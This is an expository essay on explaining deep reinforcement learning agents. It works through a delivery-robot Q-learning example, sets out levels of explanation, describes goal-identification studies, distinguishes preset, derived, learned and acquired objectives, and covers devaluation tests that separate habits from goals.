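# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents: perception, preset objectives and learned objectives

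## How a deep reinforcement learning agent works and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game or a warehouse floor, and receives a numerical reward for each step. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights, turns the agent's observations into actions. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go and at the video game Dota 2, and engineers are developing them for driving, robotics and medical treatment.

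It is often hard to explain why a deep reinforcement learning agent acts as it does. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised him and the commentators and changed the course of the game. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021), even David Silver, one of the researchers behind the program, reportedly had no insight into the move until he went through the program's calculations.

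The field that tries to do better is called explainable reinforcement learning. Puiutta and Veith (2020) knew of no earlier overview when they surveyed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. Most methods describe how an agent's input led to its action, and few describe the action's purpose. Dazeley and colleagues connect this gap with the kind of objective an agent has. They argue that there is little to explain about a single objective that the designer set before training. There is more to explain when an agent selects subgoals or switches between objectives as it runs, because the people around it do not automatically know what it is trying to achieve. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how these agents work.

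### States, actions and rewards

A robot that delivers parcels inside a building, for example, acts in a series of time steps. At step $t$, its state $s_t$ consists of its position and its camera's view of the corridors. The robot takes an action $a_t$, such as turning left, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$.

The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards. This robot's designer set the rewards at +10 for arriving, −1 for each step and −8 for a slip. A robot that slips still completes its trip. Two routes lead to the destination. The short one takes 3 steps, and the second step crosses a spill where the robot has a 50% chance of slipping. The long one takes 6 steps on dry floor.

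The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. It may name one action for each state or give every action a probability. Training searches for a policy with a large expected return, the return being the sum of rewards from now on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

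where $T$ is the step at which the task ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, which is a mild push to hurry. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. When a task has a known length the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ and count every reward in full, and the delivery robot works that way.

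### Q-values and how an agent learns them

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

At the junction where the two routes part, the robot has two actions to compare:

$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{short}) = 10 - 3 - 0.5 \times 8 = 3$$

$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{long}) = 10 - 6 = 4$$

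The long route has the higher Q-value, so the robot takes it, but the margin is small enough for discounting to reverse the choice. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route would be worth about 1.8 and the long route about 1.2, because the 10 points for arrival shrink more over six steps than over three. The robot would then risk the spill. The discount factor can thus decide the route, though few people would list it among the robot's aims.

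Nobody gives the robot these figures. It has to estimate them from its own trips, and a standard way of doing so is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,y$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached, and $y$ is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the highest value currently stored for the next action. The second line moves the old estimate toward $y$. The learning rate $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes.

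Suppose all estimates start at zero and $\eta = 1$, so that each new figure replaces the old one. On the robot's first trip along the long route, only the last step earns a positive reward, and its estimate becomes $-1 + 10 = 9$. On the second trip, the fifth step leads to a state worth 9, so its estimate becomes 8. The value moves back one step per trip, and on the sixth trip the estimate for taking the long route at the junction becomes 4. Results on the short route vary more because the robot can slip. Once the robot has learned that the last step is worth 9, the crossing yields $-1 + 9 = 8$ when it stays upright and $-1 - 8 + 9 = 0$ when it slips. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate would keep jumping between 8 and 0. A learning rate that shrinks over time settles it near the average of 4, and the estimate for the first step then comes to about 3.

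The agent must also keep trying actions that look second-best, because it can't learn from actions it never takes. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. Q-learning provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action and the learning rate shrinks suitably, as Murphy notes, though this guarantee is for estimates kept in a table.

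### What the neural network adds

A robot that knows only which of a dozen floor tiles it is on can keep its Q-values in a table. This doesn't work for a robot that steers by camera, because the same image hardly ever recurs exactly and a table can't apply what the robot learned from one image to a similar one. A deep reinforcement learning agent instead uses a neural network, which takes the image as input and computes the Q-values. Because the network uses the same weights for every image, a correction made after one spill also changes the estimates for spills that look similar.

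Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this could work from raw pixels. Their network took in the last four screens of a video game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and put out one Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allowed. With the same design throughout, it did better than earlier methods on six of seven games and better than a human expert on three. Training follows the logic of the table. Each correction adjusts the weights $w$ a little so as to reduce the squared gap

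$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\right)^2$$

As Murphy points out, the target on the left depends on the same weights as the estimate on the right, so each update to the estimate also changes the target. Practical systems need extra techniques to keep training stable.

Other deep agents learn the policy directly. Their network outputs actions or action probabilities, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return. Many of these agents also train a second estimator of how good a state or an action is, but some have no Q-values, so explanation methods that rely on Q-values cannot be used on them.

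A neural network is harder to interpret than a table of values. The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give imply roughly 680,000 weights, which is small by later standards, and no single weight represents a ball or a wall. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call it intractable to follow each parameter and scale the account up to the whole network. A table would also leave some things unexplained. It would show that the robot's short route is worth 3 and its long route 4, but each value combines the time taken and the risk of a fall into one number, without showing how much each contributed.

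### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Most research on explaining neural networks developed around supervised learning, where a network learns from examples that people have labelled. The standard example is an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and outputs a label. Pointing to the parts of the photograph that produced the label is usually enough to explain it. At any single step, a deep agent looks much the same, since it takes in an image and outputs an action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that methods made for classifiers therefore run on agents with little change, but they also describe why the resulting explanations leave out a great deal.

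An agent's actions change its later inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. The robot reaches the middle of the long corridor only because it turned that way at the junction. Dazeley and colleagues treat this link between successive states as a basis for causal explanations that a classifier cannot offer. An agent's actions also affect the examples it learns from. Mnih and colleagues observe that if the action the network rates highest switches from left to right, its training examples shift from the left side to the right. Some popular explanation methods rely on a fixed set of training examples, which such an agent does not have.

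The reward may also come many steps after the action that earned it. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that in most games only the final position carries a reward, and the learning algorithm has to pass that value back through all the earlier moves. Mnih and colleagues describe delays of thousands of steps. The delivery robot's first step gives a reward of −1 whichever way it turns, so the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer the long route. The two turns differ in the possible slip one step later and the arrival three or six steps away.

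Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the consequences with a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, past squares of ice that occasionally bring a heavy penalty. One could explain a move to the right by the blue key the agent picked up earlier, or by the blue lock it is trying to reach. One could also explain it by the agent's preference for speed over safety, which makes it willing to step on the ice but is not visible in the picture.

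A policy network computes its action from its present input and its weights, so in a mechanical sense those two fully explain the action. If the agent is holding a key, for example, the key matters only because the present state includes that fact. But the weights were shaped by the rewards that followed similar actions during training, and an explanation based on the input takes those weights for granted. Explaining why turning left was a good idea, or whether it was, requires looking at what happens after the turn and how the reward function scores it.

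### Four terms for explanations

Surveys of the field sort explanations by when they arise and how much they cover. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for an agent that wasn't designed to explain itself. A built-in explanation, usually called "intrinsic" in the literature, comes from the form of the agent itself, such as a policy written as a short decision tree that a person can read. Explanations can also be local, covering a single decision such as the robot's turn at the junction, or global, covering the whole policy, such as how the robot generally handles wet floors.

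The distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanation is not always clear. One well-known method writes a car-racing policy as a short, readable program by searching for one that imitates a trained network. Puiutta and Veith classify the method as built-in because the program that drives the car is readable. Gajcin and Dusparic classify it as post-hoc because an opaque network is trained first. The program lapped more slowly than a deep agent, but it drove more smoothly and coped better with tracks it had not been trained on.

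### What a bystander could ask

Someone standing at the junction is puzzled to see the robot turn away from the short corridor and take a route twice as long. Qing and colleagues describe drivers who are similarly puzzled when their navigation system sends them on an odd detour without giving a reason. The system may only be avoiding a traffic jam.

If the bystander asks what the robot saw, the answer is the spill. On a dry floor, the short route would have been worth $10 - 3 = 7$, and the robot would have gone straight ahead. Dazeley and colleagues call this a zero-order explanation, one that traces an action to the input just received.

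Besides asking what the robot saw, the bystander might ask what it was trying to achieve, and the spill alone does not answer that second question. If the designer had set the penalty for a slip at 4 instead of 8, the short route would have been worth 5, and the robot would have driven across the wet floor even though it saw the same spill. The two routes are equally good at a penalty of 6, and any higher penalty sends the robot the long way round. A bystander who knows only that the robot saw the spill therefore cannot tell whether it treats a slip as equal to eight steps' delay or would accept almost any delay to avoid one.

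## Explaining a reaction and explaining an objective

The bystander at the junction had two questions, which require different levels of explanation. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) describe four such levels in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*. They adapted the levels from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, where researchers ask how much intention they must attribute to an animal to explain what it does.

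### The levels of explanation

The lowest level is the zero-order, or reactive, explanation, which includes the answer about the spill. One example is a vervet monkey that raises the alarm when it sees a snake in the grass. If the monkey does this automatically, it has no motive, and the snake is the whole explanation. Questions about which objects an agent detected, or whether a different input would have changed its decision, also belong at this level.

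A first-order (disposition) explanation describes the agent's internal disposition towards its surroundings, so far as this motivated the decision. If the monkey notices a rich colour through the trees and moves towards it, a reactive explanation would be that it saw what could be fruit, but this gives no reason for going there. The first-order explanation adds the monkey's desire for sweet fruit. The higher levels are second-order (social) explanations, which refer to what the agent takes others to believe or intend, and Nth-order (cultural) explanations, which refer to what others expect of the agent.

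Dazeley and colleagues define an agent's disposition to include beliefs (such as where an object is once it has gone out of view), memories of past events and simulated emotions, as well as the objective. A delivery robot with a memory might turn away from the short corridor before its camera shows any water, because it found a spill there an hour ago. Citing that memory would be a first-order explanation, but the bystander would still not know what the robot was trying to achieve.

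### How people explain what others do

People seldom explain each other's actions only as reactions. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people typically explain deliberate actions by goals or intentions. In one study he describes, participants rated "Fred was hungry" as a better explanation of why Fred went to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket", and rated the two together higher still. When an action fails, as when Fred wants a coffee but doesn't get one, his lack of money becomes a more important part of the explanation.

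The most developed account that Miller discusses comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. In Malle's scheme, people give mere causes for unintentional behaviour, such as a wheel slipping on a wet floor. For intentional behaviour they have three kinds of explanation:

- Reasons are the desires and beliefs in the light of which someone acted. The robot took the long corridor to reach its destination without slipping.
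- The causal history of those reasons lies further back, in things like personality and culture. Miller puts an agent's tendency to minimise cost here, because it stays the same from one plan to the next, much like a personality trait.
- Enabling factors account for the action's success. The long corridor was open.

A reward function can supply both reasons and causal history. The robot's destination would serve as a reason, while the 8-point penalty for a slip is closer to a trait, which is part of causal history. Someone who asks about the robot's objective may want either kind of explanation.

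People also attribute intentions to shapes and machines. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), which compared explanations by purpose with mechanistic and counterfactual ones, reports the same tendency for self-driving cars. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) object on these grounds to methods that explain an agent's action only by features of its current state, since people generally look for a different kind of explanation.

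This research shows what people want from an explanation, but not what is true of the agent. The triangles, for example, had no intentions. Miller notes that everyday talk of beliefs and desires describes how we think we think, and may not give the real causes of behaviour. The goal is also not always the most useful thing to mention. Miller reports experiments by Broekens and colleagues with programs that store explicit beliefs and goals. People preferred to hear the goal when one action was enough to reach it, but when the action belonged to a longer sequence, they also valued hearing about the next step.

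### The Causal XRL Framework

Dazeley and colleagues used this kind of research to build the Causal XRL (explainable reinforcement learning) Framework. They started from a network by the psychologists Gisela Böhm and Hans-Rüdiger Pfister of the causes that people cite when they explain behaviour. A student who only just passed an exam might explain that it was difficult, that this upset her, and that she therefore lowered her goal to passing. The framework has the same seven nodes, renamed to suit a reinforcement learning agent, with arrows running from cause to effect.

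A more elaborate delivery robot might work in a hospital and switch between delivering parcels and recharging. If it delivers a parcel late, the late delivery is the *outcome*, meaning a change in the environment or in the agent. An outcome can result from an *action*, such as turning back at the junction, or from an *event* that the agent did not intend or control, such as a wheel slipping or a person stepping into its path.

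The action results from a *goal*, in this case reaching the charger. A goal may serve a higher goal. Here, the robot needs power to deliver the rest of the day's parcels. A goal may also result from a *disposition*, which in this framework means a temporary internal condition that makes the agent switch goals, such as a battery reading that has crossed a safety threshold. This meaning is narrower than the one in the definition of first-order explanation, where disposition includes the goal itself.

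Two more nodes influence the disposition. An *expectation* is what the surrounding society requires of the agent, such as keeping out of the way of a doctor rushing through an emergency ward. *Perception* covers the state the agent receives and anything the agent extracts or infers from that state.

Zero-order explanations cover perception and action, and first-order explanations cover goals and dispositions. Explaining an event takes a second-order explanation, because the agent needs some model of what others will do. Explaining an expectation takes an Nth-order explanation. An explanation can leave out nodes. For example, someone with a scratched hand may just say that she tripped, and her listener will infer that she tried to break the fall.

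Most existing research fits a simplified version of the framework that keeps only perception, action and outcome. Dazeley and colleagues assume in this version that the agent has a single preset goal. The goal can be left out because users often know it already or can work it out by watching, and otherwise a developer can add it to the explanation. The simplified version also omits disposition and expectation, because neither can affect a fixed goal, and events, because standard reinforcement learning does not model what lies outside the agent's control. Dazeley and colleagues then link perception to action with a dotted arrow that is not in the full framework. For the original delivery robot, the whole explanation would be that it saw the spill, turned left and arrived after six steps.

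There is less reason to remove the goal node than the others. Dazeley and colleagues intend that node to show both why the agent has its current goal and how the goal affected the action. A fixed reward function explains why the robot has its goal, but not how that goal led to the left turn. The simplified framework also allows explanations such as "this route is safer", where the reward function defines what counts as better. These explanations refer to future results and what the agent gains from them, yet Dazeley and colleagues class them as zero-order. The level assigned to a method is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its explanations convey anything about the objective.

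### A working test

A more direct way to check whether an explanation concerns the objective is to change the objective, keep the input and the action the same, and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it can't help anyone tell the two objectives apart.

The delivery robot allows two such comparisons. In the first, the designer raises the penalty for a slip from 8 to 20. The short route is then worth $10 - 3 - 0.5 \times 20 = -3$, and the long route is still worth 4. In the second, slips carry no penalty, but the robot earns 4 points for collecting mail on the third step of the long corridor. The short route is then worth 7, and the long route is worth $10 - 6 + 4 = 8$. The original robot and both variants see the same spill and turn left.

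| Explanation | Original robot | Slip penalty of 20 | Mail robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence naming the next action | It will turn left | The same | The same |
| Saliency map | Marks the spill | Marks the spill | Probably marks something else |
| Counterfactual input | On a dry floor, it would go straight | The same | With no mail to collect, it would go straight |
| Video summary | Avoids wet floors | Avoids even slightly wet floors | Drives through puddles and stops for mail |
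| Expected rewards on the chosen route | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 | The same | −1, −1, +3, −1, −1, +9 |

The sentence about the next action always fails the test, because the test holds the action fixed. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most affect the network's output, is only slightly better. The map would probably change for the mail robot, because its choice doesn't depend on the water. But a bright patch over the spill shows only that the spill affected the output, and doesn't indicate the penalty. Two networks trained on the same reward from different random starting weights can also produce different maps, so a changed map need not mean a changed objective.

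A counterfactual input is a version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that would have led to a different decision. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns what change to the application would get it accepted. For the robot, how much a counterfactual reveals about the penalty depends largely on how finely the method can vary the input. If the floor were dry, the robot would go straight ahead whether the penalty for a slip was 8 points or 20. But the short route is worth 7 minus the risk of a slip times its penalty, so the original robot would switch to it once the risk fell below 37.5%, and the more cautious robot only below 15%. Someone could calculate the penalties from these thresholds, but not from a picture of a slightly smaller spill with no figure for the risk.

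Expected rewards come straight from the objective, but the list for the chosen route doesn't reveal the higher penalty because the robot never crosses the spill on that route. The penalty appears only in the list for the rejected route, which is −1, −5, +9 for the original robot and −1, −11, +9 for the cautious one. Miller's review also supports comparing the two routes, since he found that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*. A video summary can instead show other situations in which the objectives lead to different behaviour, but it works only if the clips include such situations and the viewer draws the right conclusion.

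Experiments can test whether people do draw the right conclusion. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asked volunteers whether an explanation belonged to a Pacman agent trained to hunt a ghost or to one trained to eat all the food. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked participants about the strategies of Pacman agents that gave different weights to parts of the score. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this kind of goal prediction from predicting an agent's next action.

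In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four explanation methods in this way with 100 participants. They trained four agents on Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and gave each agent a different reward function. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

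| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two methods that look ahead did best, but the one that shows expected rewards did so only because of its results on a single goal. With this method, participants recognised the agent in 50.5% of cases when its goal was to die, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards, and did little better than chance on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network.

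The experiment was more lenient than the working test in one respect. The four agents could choose different actions on the same screen, so the sentence naming the next action could have contained a clue, but people still did little better than chance with it. The video's success is only a modest one for explanation methods, because a video lets people infer the goal from behaviour without showing how the agent made its choice. Participants were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they felt they understood an explanation. This is also a reason for caution about the studies of human explanation, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't inform them.

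### Reactive agents and reactive explanations

In this literature, "reactive" also describes agents. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) sorts agents by how they choose their actions. A deliberative agent uses an internal model of the world to plan how to reach its goals. A reactive agent responds directly to what it observes, one action at a time, without such a model. Hybrid agents combine the two.

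By this standard, the delivery robot is reactive. It learned by Q-learning, which is model-free, so it never builds a model to predict what its actions will lead to. At the junction, it only compares two Q-values. For the same reason, Sado and colleagues class model-free deep reinforcement learning, and the methods for explaining it, as reactive. One of these methods is reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into named parts.

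Dazeley and colleagues discuss reward decomposition for comparing actions, and they expect it to help explain the goals and dispositions behind an agent's choices. Their classification differs from that of Sado and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because one concerns the agent and the other concerns the explanation. For the delivery robot, the short route's value of 3 would split into +10 for arrival, −3 for time and −4 for slips, and the long route's value of 4 into +10, −6 and 0. With the higher penalty, the −4 would become −10. This explanation passes the working test even though the robot doesn't plan. Conversely, a robot that plans its route on a map is deliberative, but a saliency map of its camera image would still be a reactive explanation.

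Dazeley and colleagues partly conflate the two ideas when they argue that a purely reactive system can only give zero-order explanations. They mean image classifiers and similar networks, and they list reinforcement learning separately, among the approaches that have some notion of a desire. A model-free agent's Q-values can reflect its objective even if the agent does not represent that objective, because training fitted those values to the reward.

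The agent's type still affects how much we can claim when we explain its objective. In their survey, Dazeley and colleagues concede that an agent without a model is "essentially learning a habit, rather than a goal". Heider held that someone who acts intentionally and meets an obstacle will try another way to the same end. In a well-known illustration that Miller repeats, Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the barrier. If someone locks a door on the long route, a robot that plans can search its map for a way round. The Q-learning robot has only the values it learned when the door was open, so it may keep driving up to the door until it has learned new ones.

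## Preset, derived and learned objectives

One observer might think the Q-learning robot at the locked door is trying to reach its destination, while another might think it is repeating what used to work. Who is right depends partly on what they mean by the robot's "objective", a word researchers use for at least four things.

### Four senses of "objective"

A *preset objective* is the single objective that the designer fixed before training by writing the reward function. The delivery robot's reward function, for example, assigns points to arrivals, steps and slips. The reward function is part of the training program. A trained Q-learning robot needs only its Q-values to act, so it would still take the same turns if an engineer deleted the reward function after training.

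A *derived objective* is a subgoal or a set of priorities that the agent, or a higher-level program, selects during operation. When the hospital robot interrupts its deliveries to recharge, recharging is its derived objective. The designer knows which subgoals are possible but not which one is active at a given time.

A *learned reward function* comes from people's choices or demonstrations. For example, hospital staff could watch pairs of trips and pick the better one in each, and a program could then find the slip penalty that best fits their choices. Training can use the learned function just like a handwritten reward, so the function need not change while the agent runs.

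An *acquired goal* is what the trained policy actually pursues. If every destination in training had a green door, the robot might have learned to head for green doors. It would have earned full reward, and nobody would notice until the robot encountered a destination with a door of another colour.

| Sense | Where it is | Who knows it | Can it change after training? | What an explanation must supply |
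|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset objective | The reward function in the training program | The designer and anyone the designer tells | Only if the designer rewrites it, and the policy then needs retraining | The rewards, and how they made one action better than another |
| Derived objective | Usually a variable or an input in the running agent | Anyone who can read that variable at the time | Yes, often many times a day | The current subgoal or priority, the reason for selecting it, and its effect on the action |
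| Learned reward function | Numbers or network weights that fit the human data | Often nobody in full | Only if someone fits it again | What the function rewards, and which human judgements support this |
| Acquired goal | Spread through the policy's weights | Nobody, until someone investigates | Yes, if training continues | Evidence from situations where different goals would lead to different actions |

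An agent can have several of these kinds of objective at once. Every trained agent has a training reward, either handwritten or fitted to data, and a policy that may or may not pursue what that reward measures. Some agents also select subgoals.

### What "learned or derived" covers

Dazeley and colleagues contrast preset objectives with approaches where "the goal is learnt or derived". Their example is deep multiobjective reinforcement learning, and all four papers they cite for it concern agents with several objectives. The designer of such an agent typically writes every objective in advance, and only the priorities among them, which are a derived objective, vary. The example doesn't include a reward function fitted to human data.

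Elsewhere in the same paper, their usage is broader. They define a desire as a predefined or learned aim, and they describe a self-driving car whose motivations include subgoals it has worked out and parameters that it has learned or the user has set. In their survey, Dazeley and colleagues also discuss agents that have learned which sequence of subgoals leads to their main goal, although the designer still wrote the reward these agents learn to earn.

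These cases need different explanations, even when the behavior is the same, such as a hospital robot avoiding the emergency ward. If its battery is low and the charger is elsewhere, the explanation should give the battery reading and the switch to recharging. If the staff's choices produced a penalty for entering the ward, the explanation should mention the penalty and those choices, and someone may want to check that the staff meant to discourage every visit. If the robot is only following green doors and the ward has none, neither explanation is true, even if the robot's log and reward function are accurate.

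The claim that a preset objective leaves little to explain is plausible only for the reward function, which the designer can just show to people. The goal an agent acquires still needs explaining, because an agent with a preset reward can pursue something that nobody intended.

### The objection that there is only a habit

Dazeley and colleagues remark that an agent without a model learns a habit rather than a goal. They write that such an agent only maximises its long-term average reward, although people may think it aims to achieve a goal. On this view, an explanation of what the agent was trying to achieve would describe a goal it doesn't have.

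Psychologists had the same problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because food followed its earlier presses and strengthened the response. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these theories to Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike, respectively, and explain that the theories make contradictory predictions. A rat that presses because it expects food should press less when it no longer wants food or when the lever no longer produces it.

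Outcome devaluation tests whether behaviour responds to a change in the outcome's value. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food compartment to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats can't learn anything new about the pellets during the test. Psychologists call the lever pressing goal-directed if it drops sharply and habitual if it continues.

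Rats show both patterns. After moderate training, they press less for the devalued food. After extensive training, they keep pressing unless they have learned two actions for two different foods. Entering the food compartment, which comes right before the reward, also seems to stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, but Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this weaker. Damage to one part of the brain prevents the shift to habit, and damage to some other parts removes the sensitivity even after moderate training. This suggests that two systems are involved.

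Daw and colleagues identify the two systems with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-based* system learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. It calculates an action's value when needed by searching a tree of possible consequences. A *model-free* system stores one number for each action, its long-run value, without recording which outcomes that number came from, so the number stays the same when an outcome loses its value. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, but each further step adds error. Stored values need more experience but are easy to look up, so the brain tends to rely on them after long training, especially for actions several steps away from the reward.

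### Devaluing the delivery robot's mail

The same test applies to the mail robot from the earlier comparison, which turns left to earn 4 points by collecting mail on the third step. Its Q-values for the six steps of the long route are 8, 9, 10, 7, 8 and 9.

An engineer now makes the mail worthless and puts the robot down just before the mail a few times, so that it can learn this. The Q-value of the third step falls from 10 to $-1 + 7 = 6$. The engineer then switches off learning and takes the robot back to the junction, where it still has

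$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{long}) = 8, \qquad Q(\text{junction}, \text{short}) = 7$$

The robot turns left to fetch worthless mail. Q-learning corrects an action's estimated value only after the robot takes that action, and the robot has not turned left since the mail lost its value. With learning switched on and a learning rate of 1, the robot would need two more trips to correct its choice. The first trip would lower the value of the second step to $-1 + 6 = 5$. The second trip would lower the value of turning left to $-1 + 5 = 4$, and the next time it reached the junction, the robot would go straight ahead. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a model-free system can't adjust its policy to a change until it directly experiences the long-term consequences.

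A robot that plans with a map and an up-to-date list of rewards would calculate that the long route is now worth $10 - 6 = 4$ and immediately take the short route.

By this test, the Q-learning robot therefore has a habit, as the objection claims. But the explanation should still mention the mail, because the robot would never have learned to turn left without those 4 points. The explanation has to refer to past rewards: the robot turns left because doing so earned more when the mail had value. Saying that it turns left *in order to* collect valuable mail would wrongly suggest that it will stop once the mail is worthless.

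The word "habit" also has more than one meaning. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a dispute over whether habits involve stored values. On the value-free account, repeating a behaviour in a situation is enough to strengthen the link between the two. The Q-learning robot has no habit of that kind, since repeating a turn does not by itself raise the turn's Q-value.

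### What the test can and cannot settle

An agent can pass the devaluation test without planning. Suppose the mail robot stored a list of what it expects after turning left, namely six steps, one mail collection and one arrival. Multiplying each item by its current reward gives

$$6 \times (-1) + 1 \times 4 + 1 \times 10 = 8$$

If the reward for mail drops to 0, the total immediately becomes 4 and the robot goes straight ahead. This is close to a *successor representation*, in which an agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation studies effectively changed only the rewards, so this kind of storage could explain their results as well as planning. Changing what the actions lead to is a better way to tell the two apart. If someone locks the long corridor and marks this on the map, the planning robot will avoid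 it, but the stored list will still include an arrival.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a version of the test for artificial agents, which Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent on a grid first learns that one exit gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The researchers then cut the better exit's reward to 1 and train the agent only in a small area around that exit, which it can leave only by finishing the episode. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes that the agent receives no signal that anything has changed. To pass, the agent must head for the other exit when it starts elsewhere on the grid.

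The model-free agent that Wan and colleagues tested kept going to the devalued exit. Of the three agents they tested that learned a model of the grid, only one passed. One of the two that failed updated only the value of the square it was on, so the change had no effect beyond the small area. The other's model predicted two steps ahead from a single action, so its predictions reflected the agent's old behaviour. Both mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit, and scored worse than the model-free agent. All three model-learning agents had learned the original task about equally well.

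Wan and colleagues ran a similar test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep agents that learn a model from images, and both adapted poorly. Earlier work had found that MuZero, another deep model-based agent, also adapted poorly. So having a model is not enough to make an agent goal-directed by this test, and some networks trained without a model may develop something like planning internally. These experiments changed only the rewards, but *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions, including one that also changes the effects of actions.

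Behaviour alone can also be ambiguous, because the same action may come from a goal, a habit or both (*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, 2026). In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) suggest devaluing an outcome for two copies of an agent, one trained briefly and one trained for a long time. They warn that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so they would also test whether it has learned which outcome each response earns and, where the network's structure allows, silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent then stops working for the devalued outcome, an overly strong habit had probably kept it working. Long training may not reliably produce habits, though. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce them in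 healthy people by overtraining and failed each time.

### Agents that take their goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses its action based on the state and a goal $g$, so its Q-values have the form $Q(s, a, g)$. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) distinguishes goal-directed from habitual behaviour by including the goal as an additional input only in its model of goal-directed behaviour.

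An engineer could train one network to fetch the mail or to go to the destination, depending on this input. In effect, the robot would have a separate habit for each goal, and the input would select which one it follows. At the junction, the robot turns left for the mail and goes straight ahead for the destination. If the mail becomes worthless and someone changes the input to "destination", the robot changes course immediately, with no further training. If nobody changes the input, it turns left as before, because the stored values for fetching mail don't reflect whether anyone still wants it.

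Whether the robot as a whole passes the devaluation test therefore depends on what sets the switch. A fixed timetable would keep sending it for the mail after the mail had lost its value, so the robot would fail. It would pass if a program set the switch by comparing what each goal is currently worth, and the goal the program selected would be a derived objective.

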